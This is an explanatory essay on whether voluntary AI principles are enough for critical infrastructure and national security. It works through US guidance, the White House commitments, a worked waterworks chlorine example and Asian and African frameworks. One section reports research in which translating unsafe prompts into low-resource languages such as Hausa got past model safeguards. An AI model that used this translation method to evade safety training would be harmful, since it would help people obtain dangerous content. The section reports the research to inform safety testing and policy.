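# Are voluntary AI principles enough for critical infrastructure and national security?

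## What voluntary principles are and what "sufficient" means

Governments and companies govern much of artificial intelligence (AI) through documents that nobody has a legal duty to follow. These include guidance from public agencies, industries' own codes, and public promises by company heads. Laws enforced through inspections and fines cover other parts of the field. As AI moves into power stations, waterworks, banks and armed forces, its failures can hurt people who never chose to use it, and governments have to decide whether documents without legal force are enough in these settings.

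Voluntary principles are published statements of how people should build or use AI that no one is legally required to follow. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four non-binding principles that plant owners "can follow": understand AI, weigh the case for using it in the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

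A voluntary commitment is narrower. It is a specific public promise that a named company or body makes without any legal duty to do so. In 2023 the White House obtained eight such promises from fifteen AI companies, and Apple became the sixteenth a year later. One of the promises was to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority can enforce by law, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. An older example is cap-and-trade, under which a firm must hold enough permits to cover the pollution it emits, and the regulator can penalise a shortfall. The possibility of a penalty makes the rule binding, even though the firm can choose to pollute and pay. Inaraja Vera (2025) argues in *Voluntary Regulation* that if this choice made the rule voluntary, every law with a fine attached would be voluntary too.

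### Three things people mean by "voluntary"

Companies can choose whether to adopt CISA's principles and whether to follow them. In practice, the same was true of the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created a mechanism to monitor those commitments. They argue that without penalties, a company can stay out, sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or do it in a way that outsiders cannot verify.

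Other schemes are voluntary to join but enforceable once a company has joined. American companies that want to receive personal data from Europe can join the Data Privacy Framework, which the US Commerce Department runs. The department's Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists the respondent's obligation as "Voluntary". But only companies already under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a similar authority may join, and once a company has certified its own compliance, the FTC can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice. Inaraja Vera treats this as normal for government-run voluntary programmes, where members who take the benefits also take on the obligations.

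Companies also make some nominally voluntary promises under threat of legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that polluters reach with a regulator because a legislature might otherwise impose something on them. The threat can take forms other than a bill, and *Ruling by bullying*, a study of internet regulation, places such threats on a range from verbal pressure to hearings and white papers. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, argues that the effect depends on whether companies believe the legislator means it and on how likely they think the law is to pass. In the simplest version, a company that expects a law to cost it $50 million, and thinks the law has a 10 per cent chance of passing, has reason to spend up to $5 million on good behaviour that would avert it. If the chance falls to 1 per cent, that amount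 falls to $500,000.

The White House accord, the safety agreement that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is hard to place on this scale. Its text states that it "may make sense to codify" its steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

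These distinctions matter because people use evidence from one kind of scheme to judge another. Energy Star, the US label for efficient appliances and buildings, has a reputation as a great success of voluntary regulation. It belongs to a class of programmes that Inaraja Vera defines by their eligibility requirements, specific benefits for members and a government agency in charge. Its record is therefore decent evidence for schemes with those features but weak evidence for pledges with none of them.

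Inaraja Vera argues that the threat of future regulation can reduce enrolment in an existing voluntary programme. Some governments have instead promised participants an exemption from later rules, as Minnesota did for farmers who joined its water-quality programme.

### Where the question arises, and whom a regime can bind

In American law, critical infrastructure means systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from this definition. Because the definition is based on the consequences of losing a system, it covers power, water, transport and finance, whatever technology they use.

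The phrase "AI in critical infrastructure" also covers much AI that could not hurt anyone. According to CISA, the models used close to machinery are mostly predictive, such as those that detect early signs of equipment failure. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are typically used in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The phrase therefore covers both a model that helps set a water company's chemical doses, which could poison a town, and a drafting assistant in the company's billing department.

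A national security use is one in which armed forces or an intelligence service rely on AI for their own work. These uses also vary widely in how much harm they can do. ARI's examples range from predicting when vehicles need maintenance to real-time targeting in US operations in Iran. The CIA has also used AI to produce an intelligence report autonomously.

A regime for either setting can bind three parties. The developer trains the model. The operator runs the plant, network or service that uses it. The government user is an army, intelligence service or other public body, and is awkward to bind because the state would be both rule-maker and customer. Suppose a utility buys control software that a vendor built on another company's model. The developer may not know that its model is helping to run a pumping station, and the utility probably can't examine how the model was trained. A promise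 from either one therefore doesn't cover the other's responsibilities.

The 2023 commitments had a version of this problem. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had asked the same things of companies in very different positions, so some that largely do not develop models had promised to protect model weights.

### The working parts of a regime

Any regime, voluntary or compulsory, needs a requirement, a reason to comply, a way to check compliance, a consequence for non-compliance, and a body able to run all this. The three schemes described above are all called voluntary, but they differ considerably in these parts.

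| Working part | CISA's principles | 2023 White House commitments | Data Privacy Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Four general principles for operators | Eight promises, often vague | Privacy principles that a member must implement in full |
| Reason to comply | A safer plant | Reputation | A recognised route for personal data from Europe |
| Check | The operator's own | None set up | Yearly re-certification; official questionnaires after credible complaints |
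| Consequence | None | None beyond embarrassment | Removal from a public list; action by the FTC |
| Body | Agencies that advise | None | The Commerce Department, with the FTC behind it |

A regime can have either verification or enforcement without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations, and leaves enforcement out of its scope. For example, an auditor who finds a fault but can only record it provides verification without enforcement.

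Other parts of a voluntary scheme stop working without the independent certifier, listed last in the table. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four settings for governing AI models while they are in use. Under industry self-regulation, the participants set the standards themselves, and enforcement rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. This was the weakest of the four settings and the only one that blocked any mechanisms outright. The three it blocked all need a trusted third party to vouch for the result. The finding applies to self-regulation without an independent certifier, so an industry that paid for one might do better.

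### A test of sufficiency

"Sufficient" means more than "useful". Inaraja Vera argues, among other points, that voluntary programmes are better than no regulation where a legislature will not pass a mandatory rule. Such a programme can still leave most of the danger in place. A regime is sufficient only if the parties that matter take part, somebody can see a breach, and somebody corrects it before it does serious harm.

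The usual yardstick for voluntary programmes is a formula from two scholars of regulation, Borck and Coglianese, which Inaraja Vera reproduces:

Effectiveness = (number of participants × average effect per participant) + spillover effects

Spillovers are effects on firms that never joined. The average effect counts only what participants would not have done anyway, which is hard to measure because nobody observes what they would have done without the programme. The formula suits pollution fairly well, because one firm's tonne is much like another's, but it can mislead when one participant matters more than all the others combined.

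In a hypothetical example, a hundred plants each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. A failure at any of 99 of them does one unit of damage, but the last plant supplies the whole region, and its failure does 1,000 units. Expected damage is then 10.99 units a year. If 90 of the ordinary plants join a voluntary scheme that halves their risk and the big one stays out, participation is 90 per cent, but expected damage falls only to 10.54 units, or by about 4 per cent. The condition therefore has to be that the parties whose failures would do the most damage take part, and a high participation rate doesn't show that they do.

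Outsiders can find it hard to see whether a company has breached its commitments. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories using public evidence, and eleven received zero for protecting model weights. A zero could mean that the company had done nothing, or that it had good security and did not publish the details. Neither the researchers nor the public can tell which. This kind of secrecy is often legitimate, which is a reason to give some trusted outsider private access.

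*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the voluntary commitments of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It concluded that no institution can compel these companies to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. It still rated their capacity for correction as "strained" rather than "failing", because they sometimes correct themselves. That rating seems fair, but it means that correction depends on the company that made the mistake.

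A binding rule can fail the same test, because it may not reach a foreign developer or the inspector may not understand the model. Technical expertise in advanced AI sits in a handful of companies while the government is trying to catch up, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If the officials enforcing a law can't tell a safe system from a dangerous one, the law provides a consequence but no check.

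### Why high stakes change the test

In most industries, failures are small enough that people can learn from them and improve the safety regime. If a faulty toaster burns a few kitchens, the maker recalls it and improves the next model. Serious infrastructure failures are large, and too rare to show whether a regime is working. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 2 per cent, ten years will pass without one about 82 per cent of the time. If a voluntary scheme halves that yearly chance, this rises to about 90 per cent. A decade without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence that the scheme made a difference.

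Failures also spread. CISA lists "cascading compromise" among the possible results of an attack on AI in a plant. ARI adds that only a few companies build the foundation models that everyone else's software relies on, so a vulnerability in one model can appear in many sectors at once. Plants that share a vulnerability can then all fail on the same day instead of at different times.

And much of the harm is an external cost, one that falls on people other than the company that could have prevented it. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the company $100 million and everybody else $900 million. The safeguard is worth $10 million a year to society and $1 million to the company, which will decline to buy it if it looks only at its own books. No bad faith is involved. (Where an operator would lose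 its own dam or refinery in the accident, the gap is smaller, and voluntary care looks correspondingly more plausible.)

All three conditions become stricter as a result. The regime must cover every plant and developer whose failure would spread. Someone must find faults before they cause failures. A penalty imposed after a blackout helps only to the extent that fear of it changed behaviour beforehand.

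### What each side claims

The strongest argument for compulsion is that even companies that aren't reckless will pay for too little protection, because they bear only a fraction of the harm and competition punishes any company that spends more. Society can't wait for the first disaster in these settings to find out which companies cut corners. On this argument, only a public authority that can inspect a deployment and, if necessary, stop it will ensure enough protection. Egan and colleagues make part of this argument when they say that companies know too little about national security, and stand to earn too little from protecting it, to handle such risks by themselves.

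The strongest argument against compulsion is that nobody yet knows which rule to write, and it does not depend on companies being virtuous. On this view, developers and operators have the relevant knowledge, the technology changes faster than legislatures do, and a premature rule would fix today's guesses in law and shift engineers' attention from safety to paperwork. Wang and colleagues credit voluntary measures with letting companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and follow one standard across countries. Inaraja Vera adds that when a regulator lacks the information to enforce a mandate, a voluntary programme may achieve more.

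Part of this dispute is about timing. Egan and colleagues, who also warn against burdensome regulation, want the US government to prepare a plan now for compulsory information-sharing and testing, to use if the voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. Such a plan needs an agreed sign of inadequacy that would appear before a disaster.

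## Turning a general principle into a requirement for a particular plant

A plant failing a test of its safeguards would be one early sign of trouble, but somebody first has to write down what counts as passing. The principle "Humans should be able to intervene" is too vague for such a test, because almost any plant with a person and an off switch can claim to comply. It could be turned into the requirement "The shift operator must be able to take over chlorine dosing within 15 minutes," which an inspector could check by timing the takeover.

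To turn a general principle into a requirement for a particular plant, someone has to pick a specific accident, work out what action would prevent it and how quickly it must be taken, assign that action to a specific person, and choose a test that would show whether that person can do it. Most of the information needed for this is available at the plant but not to a national agency.

CISA's guidance includes a partly worked example in which a fictional company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The system should cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and moving the data must not take up more than 80 per cent of network bandwidth. The company could measure whether the system meets each of these targets. However, false alarms only have to be "rare", though they are the item on the list most likely to make operators ignore the system's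 warnings.

### What the American documents ask, and of whom

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for organisations of every kind. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One of its intended outcomes is that an organisation can override or switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended, and has made someone responsible for doing so. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the framework a higher-level educational tool, which seems right, since the same text applies to a hospital and a pumping station.

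NIST also writes "profiles", which apply the framework to a particular field. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for a profile on critical infrastructure. The profile is to offer measurable steps and cover fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing performance in stages instead of all at once). It should also help operators tell their suppliers what they need in terms the suppliers can act on. But operators will only be asked "to consider" its practices. The profile will also cover many sectors, including energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), so it can hardly set a response time for one waterworks. In April 2026 NIST was still inviting operators and suppliers to help shape it.

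In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead divided the work among the parties. Its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* makes recommendations for cloud providers, developers, operators, civil society and public bodies. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, cloud providers should check their hardware and software supply chains. Developers should test for ways their models can fail, and support independent assessment of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. Operators should maintain strong cybersecurity and be open about where they use AI. This division helps when a utility can't examine the model it has bought, because the developer has responsibilities too. Some of the advice allows exceptions. For example, developers should label AI-generated content where this is technically feasible and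 "commercially reasonable", and presumably each developer decides what is reasonable.

CISA's 2025 guidance is written for operators and, of the three, deals most directly with plant equipment. CISA tells operators to list their AI components, set thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI systems, and plan how staff would bypass a failed model. It also suggests contract terms that let the operator, rather than the vendor, control when AI features are on. The guidance doesn't specify how quickly a human must intervene, how often intervention must be tested, or which post is responsible for it.

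These documents don't have the force of law, so their standing in practice depends on whether the agency behind each one still supports it. NIST is building on its framework, and CISA referred operators to it in December 2025. CISA's own guidance is also current, and an announcement of it by the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of CISA's partners on the guidance, was still online in August 2026. The status of the DHS framework is less clear. DHS wrote it with an advisory board set up in response to an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. DHS meant to update the framework as the industry changed, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024). CISA's *Partner AI Publications* page still listed the framework in September 2025, but a listing is poor evidence that anyone is still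 updating it.

Making a principle legally binding would not by itself supply the missing detail. The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements, including human oversight, for AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster point out that the companies that make and use these systems must still work out what the requirements mean in practice. A European waterworks would therefore have to do much the same work as an American one, but a regulator would be entitled to ask for the result.

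### A waterworks that lets a model set the chlorine

Suppose a water utility lets an AI model decide when its pumps run and how much chlorine goes into the water. Too little chlorine lets germs through, and a large overdose can make people ill. The utility has read the CISA guidance, which WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed on to the water industry. It has chosen a predictive model because CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant. It has also adopted the principle that humans must be able to intervene. The plant figures that follow are made up, but a real utility could find its own.

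How fast operators must intervene depends mostly on how long water takes to move through the pipes. Say water takes 60 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the first customer, and passes a chlorine sensor after 10. The sensor averages its readings, which delays any alarm by another 5 minutes. If the model overdoses the water, the operator has 45 minutes from the alarm to stop it from reaching anyone. But the model also runs the pumps. If it doubles the flow at the same time, the water reaches the sensor in 5 minutes and the customer in 30, which leaves the operator only 20. The utility has to plan for the 20 minutes, and might set the limit at 15 to leave some margin for a confused operator in the middle of the night.

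That number largely determines who can serve as the human. An on-call engineer who lives half an hour away is too far from the plant. The utility must keep someone on site overnight, allow control from home (which gives attackers another way in), or install an automatic cut-off. Each option costs money, and under the bare principle the utility could avoid choosing. The operator also needs authority to switch the model off without first phoning a manager. And if one operator covers three plants that run the same software, a bad update could set off three alarms at once.

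The operator also has to believe the alarm. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real faults occur. If software checks the dosing every 15 minutes and wrongly raises an alarm 1 per cent of the time, it produces about 350 false alarms a year. If real faults occur twice a year, only about one alarm in 176 is genuine. An operator who has learned this from experience may well delay responding. A 15-minute requirement therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

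Some accidents happen too fast for a human to prevent. Stopping or starting large pumps abruptly can send a pressure wave through a water main and burst it within seconds. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The utility therefore needs a limit on pump switching outside the model, such as a controller that prevents pump speed from changing too quickly, regardless of the model's commands. A utility that adopted only the general principle might never find out that it doesn't work for half of what the model does.

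An operator who takes over from the model needs another way to run the plant. CISA asks for a way back to traditional automation or manual control. Here that could be the old controller, which adds chlorine in proportion to flow, and a fixed timetable for the pumps. The utility has to keep the old equipment working and its staff able to use it, and CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose their manual skills. The operator also needs a chlorine reading that the model doesn't use, which a hand-held test kit could provide, because a faulty sensor that causes an error in the model could also mislead the operator.

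The requirement also needs a schedule for practising the takeover. Suppose the takeover would fail one time in ten and nobody knows this. Four quarterly drills would all succeed about 66 per cent of the time, so a year without a failure would reveal very little. Twelve monthly drills would all succeed only about 28 per cent of the time. Monthly drills are a nuisance, but they would probably expose the fault within a year, and they keep people in practice.

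| Question | What CISA's guidance offers | What this waterworks could write down |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Clear roles and responsibilities | The licensed operator on shift, on site, who needs nobody's permission |
| How fast? | Thresholds for going back to non-AI systems | Manual control within 15 minutes of an alarm, at maximum flow |
| With what fallback? | Traditional automation or manual control | The old flow-based controller, a fixed pump timetable and chlorine tests by hand |
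| Tested how often? | Regular audits and testing | Every month, with at least three unannounced night drills a year |
| Recorded where? | Logs of AI inputs and outputs, with times | A log that neither vendor nor operator can edit, with failed drills included |

CISA also wants the AI to have its own identity in the logs, separate from any ordinary user's. After an incident, an inspector could then tell whether the model or a person had changed the dose. The utility should decide in advance what happens after a failed drill. It could take the model off direct control until the plant passes.

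A cheaper option is to let the model recommend a dose and have the operator enter it. CISA suggests putting the advice of such passive systems through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. It also prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside systems a permanent way in, and a model that only advises fits these designs more easily. But an operator who has approved 5,000 sensible recommendations may approve the next one without checking it.

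### Writing it down before the model goes in

A utility has to settle these details eventually, and there is a good case for doing so before it buys the system. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is building safeguards, few of which have emerged so far. They expect AI to gradually displace workers, which would leave fewer chances for humans to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

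They also point out that AI depends on infrastructure in turn, because data centres need power and water. At the waterworks, a model running in a distant data centre could become unavailable in the same blackout that stops half the pumps. The manual fallback has to work under those conditions too, which is a harder test than a routine drill.

Pendleton and colleagues recommend taking established practices for bringing risky technology into critical systems and applying them to AI now. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments as well as companies. They think the current boom is strong enough to cover the extra cost of resilience, but that fixing problems will become prohibitively expensive once AI is embedded.

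The waterworks example shows why that is plausible. Before signing, the utility can ask for an override and keep its old controller. Five years later, it may have scrapped the controller, and the two people who understood it may have retired. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future*, on public institutions under stress, likewise advises governments buying AI to put a decision log and a procedure for human override and rollback into the contract, because such terms are far harder to add later. A contract term is also one way to make a voluntary principle enforceable, at least by the buyer, without new legislation. A small town may lack the bargaining power to get such a term, but a standard set of terms from NIST could help.

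Industry groups report similar gaps. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, describes five sector reviews, prepared by separate organisations, that all found AI adoption outpacing governance. One sector reported this even in a mature, well-funded programme with review boards. The finding carries some weight because companies have little to gain from exaggerating it, although the alliance isn't neutral, since it wants a new "social contract" with government. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, is mainly about operational resilience. It focuses on attackers who use AI against industrial controllers, but a practised manual fallback would help there too.

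Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the state's regulator began an audit on 17 September 2026 of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. An auditor can confirm that a utility has a policy that humans can intervene, but the requirements in the table would also let the auditor ask for the last twelve drill records and come one night to watch the next drill.

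### Goals or detailed controls

Early requirements can lock in today's guesses, as opponents of mandatory rules warn, so some regulators prefer to set a goal and let the operator choose the method. A detailed control might specify which sensor a waterworks must fit and the reading at which it must sound an alarm. When such instructions go out of date, the operator has to maintain the old sensor to pass inspection as well as a better one to run the plant.

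CISA's guidance contains good evidence for this view. CISA expects operators to move from fixed alarm limits to software that detects subtler faults as they gain experience, so a rule requiring fixed limits could hold them back. It adds that current AI standards mostly suit office computing and are changing rapidly. PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, has proposed national performance goals for infrastructure that would define the minimum level of essential services. For water, such a goal might be that every hospital gets safe water at usable pressure within six hours of any failure. The utility would decide how to meet it.

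This is a good argument against specifying the sensor, but it doesn't justify leaving out the 15 minutes. That figure is itself a goal, based on the length of the pipes and the speed of the water, so it would still be right if the utility replaced its model. US drinking-water law has had a limit of this kind since 1989. Chlorine in water leaving a works that treats river or lake water may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. That limit has applied to several generations of control equipment without specifying any of them.

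Whether a goal is enough depends partly on whether anyone can measure the result before people get hurt. A sensor can measure chlorine at the outlet all day, but normal operation doesn't show whether staff can take over from the model, and a plant may go years without needing them to. The regulator then has to require drills as well. A monthly drill is a detailed control, but it seems fairly safe to write into a rule, since practice is unlikely to go out of date.

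The operator also has to be able to turn a goal into equipment and procedures. A big city's utility has engineers for this, but a town with three water staff doesn't, and it may have to guess if it is told to choose its own method. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes disparities in resources among its findings. One solution is for the regulator to publish a set of controls that counts as meeting the goal, and to revise it every year or two. The small town could copy it, and the city could do something else if it showed that its method worked as well.

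Even capable operators with measurable goals can miss a danger they share. Forty waterworks could each pass their monthly drill by counting on the same ten relief engineers. If a vendor's faulty update reached all forty on the same night, at least thirty would get no help, and no one could have found the problem from a single plant's drill records.

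## Risks that differ from one region to another

Forty plants that rely on the same ten relief engineers share a weakness because of their location. Plants in one country usually also share a language, a power grid, a few foreign suppliers and a small group of qualified inspectors. Critics often complain that general AI principles miss such dangers because they are meant to apply everywhere.

Voluntary AI principles are mostly broad enough to cover risks that differ from one region to another. "AI systems should be robust", for example, applies both to a maintenance assistant that misunderstands Hausa and to a controller that destabilises an island's grid. A more convincing complaint is that nobody works out what the principle requires of an assistant used in Hausa or a controller on an island grid.

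### Languages that safety testers rarely use

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, and they do most of this training in English. It carries over unevenly to "low-resource" languages, which have little written text for a model to learn from. Hausa and Swahili are both low-resource, though each has tens of millions of speakers. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into such languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), this raised the share of prompts that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

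*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, suggests that the problem persists. It measured whether harmful prompts in these languages produced the internal activity that accompanies a refusal in English. For most combinations of language and model, they produced less than 10 per cent of that signal. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the requests without connecting it to refusal. The figure describes activity inside the models, not how often they complied with harmful requests.

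There is also good evidence that guardrails aren't always weaker in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. The paper's statistical model separates a system's general robustness from the difficulty of the prompt, the difficulty of the language, and any extra weakness specific to a prompt in a particular language. These extra weaknesses clustered in lower-resource languages and in topics involving physical harm, such as weapons. But native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results, so part of the apparent gap came from faulty tests.

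A regulator therefore can't infer a model's safety in Khmer from its English score, or from the poor safety reputation of low-resource languages. Somebody has to test the model in Khmer and report that result separately. If attackers succeed 1 per cent of the time in nine languages and 79 per cent in a tenth, the average of 8.8 per cent doesn't match the rate in any of them.

Refusal counts can also mislead. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, describes a study of twelve Indic languages by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri. In that study, prompts that demanded answers in JSON, a rigid format programs use to exchange data, produced more refusals without stopping attacks. Tools that screen prompts and answers now cover as many as 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that much of their multilingual data is machine-translated English.

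This language gap matters less for critical infrastructure than the percentages suggest, because the predictive models closest to machinery take no instructions in any language. It does matter where night-shift workers ask a chatbot in Swahili how to isolate a pump, or where an AI agent can act on a typed request. An attacker anywhere in the world can also write in Twi, so a safeguard that fails in Twi could endanger a waterworks in Ohio. In that respect the risk is global, although Twi speakers get worse protection in everyday use.

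### Suppliers abroad, small grids and hostile neighbours

Most countries have no frontier developer of their own, so their utilities rent models and computing from foreign companies. Those companies can leave the market, or their governments can force them to stop providing service. US government restrictions on access to Anthropic's models have shown that access can depend on politics as well as payment. A manual fallback helps, as it does in a blackout, but a withdrawal could last for years and affect every customer in the country on the same day.

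Some governments are paying for local alternatives. The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, published by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2025), describes several. One is ThaiLLM, a public project to train an open-source Thai model, partly to reduce reliance on foreign AI. Singapore's SEA-LION models support Burmese, Khmer and Lao, among other languages. These projects help with language more than with dependence. ThaiLLM is meant for chatbots and similar applications, and a local model running in a foreign company's data centre can still be cut off. A utility that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids that risk but has to secure and update the model itself.

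Small grids leave less time to correct a mistake. Suppose an AI system wrongly disconnects a 100-megawatt power station on an island that uses 2,000 megawatts, so that the island loses 5 per cent of its supply. Say the spinning generators store enough energy to carry the whole load for four seconds. The grid's frequency then starts falling from 50 hertz by about 0.3 hertz a second:

Initial fall per second = frequency × share of supply lost ÷ (2 × seconds of stored energy) = 50 × 0.05 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.31 hertz

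Many grids automatically start cutting off customers when the frequency falls to around 49 hertz. If no reserve responded, this island grid would reach that level in about three seconds. On a continental grid a hundred times larger, with the same four seconds of stored energy, the same loss would take more than five minutes to lower the frequency that far. An engineer might have time to reverse the error on the larger grid but not on the island, which needs automatic protection instead.

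Large, rich countries can have strained grids too. The US Energy Department has warned that, without action, American grids won't be able to meet the growing demand from AI data centres, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

Threats from hostile neighbours are harder to address in a common document, because those neighbours may have to sign it. In February 2026, the US, the EU, China, Iran and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact at a summit in India. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) gives the number of endorsing countries and international organisations as 88, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The first summit in the series, in 2023, produced a declaration that had 28 signatories and focused much more on safety.

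MeriTalk reports that the New Delhi text is non-binding and stresses security along with "industry-led voluntary measures". A declaration that the United States, Iran and Russia can all accept was unlikely to identify one of them as a threat to another's power stations. Each government has to identify such threats itself, probably in a document that it doesn't publish.

### Too few people to do the checking

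A shortage of auditors makes every other local risk harder to find. For example, if a country has 120 utilities that use AI and a proper audit takes two specialists three weeks, auditing them all once takes 720 person-weeks. A regulator with four specialists who each work 44 weeks a year could audit each utility about once every four years, and the utility may replace its model twice in that time.

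The original *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) addresses the shortage of skills by suggesting courses, scholarships and secondments of lecturers to AI companies, and it cites a professional certificate in AI ethics and governance in Singapore. It also accepts that a dedicated governance board may be too onerous for a small company. But training takes years, and a newly certified specialist in AI ethics may know nothing about industrial equipment such as pumps. At first, a small country will probably have to borrow auditors or limit what it audits.

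### What four frameworks cover

The ASEAN guide is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that build or use AI outside the military. Its 2025 expansion adds advice for policymakers on generative AI. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute without penalties (*Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, English translation by Japanese Law Translation, 2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes duties on "high-impact" uses (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, English translation by CSET, 2025). The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, is a plan for governments and doesn't bind companies.

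| Framework | Local risks it covers | What it asks for | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guides | Weak performance in regional languages; reliance on foreign models; scarce skills | Local-language data, shared datasets, training | Nobody |
| Japan's Act | Loss of domestic AI capability; scarce skills | Businesses "must cooperate" with government measures | The government can advise but not fine |
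| South Korea's Act | Harm from AI in energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport; foreign companies with nobody to answer for them locally | Human supervision, safety records, a Korean representative | The Ministry of Science and ICT, with fines on hold |
| African Union strategy | Scarce African-language data; weak infrastructure; scarce skills | National strategies and investment | Nobody |

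Both voluntary frameworks mention language as a concern, but Japan's Act and South Korea's list of high-impact uses do not. None of the four covers a small grid's need for faster protection, although an operator could treat it as part of South Korea's duties on energy.

The ASEAN guide is fairly perceptive about local differences. It warns that a company using an off-the-shelf system may not know whose data went into it, and so may be unable to judge whether it suits local conditions. It suggests that buyers require this information in their contracts. In *From Paper to Practice*, Kristina Fong (2024) sees a limit in the guide's audience, calling it more of a practical guide for organisations than a policy playbook for governments. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* argues that the guide's effect will depend on how closely member states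 draw on it. Fulcrum, a Southeast Asian analysis site, defends the guide as a crucial first step whose flexible approach to human oversight still deals with the greatest risks. That defence is reasonable for most companies, but not for the riskiest plants.

Japan's Act makes local governments responsible for measures that reflect the "distinctive characteristics" of their areas, while the national government writes guidelines in line with international norms. The Act therefore allows for local risks but doesn't list any. If AI harms people's rights, the national government is to analyse the case and give guidance or advice, but a careless company can ignore advice. Japan's Cabinet Office presents the Act as working "along with existing laws" to promote innovation in a country that is behind in AI while reducing the risks. On that view, a Japanese waterworks remains subject to water law whatever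 software it uses. Whether the Act is enough for the waterworks then depends mostly on how well water inspectors understand AI.

### How a binding law can miss a local risk

Of the four, South Korea's Act comes closest to what supporters of mandatory rules want. Companies must arrange human supervision of high-impact AI and document their safety measures, but they need only "make efforts" to assess the AI's effect on human rights in advance, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. Richard Park (2026) reports a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), which is probably less than a utility would save by leaving one night-shift post empty for a year. Companies also have a grace period of at least a year, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*, so no fines can be imposed before late January 2027.

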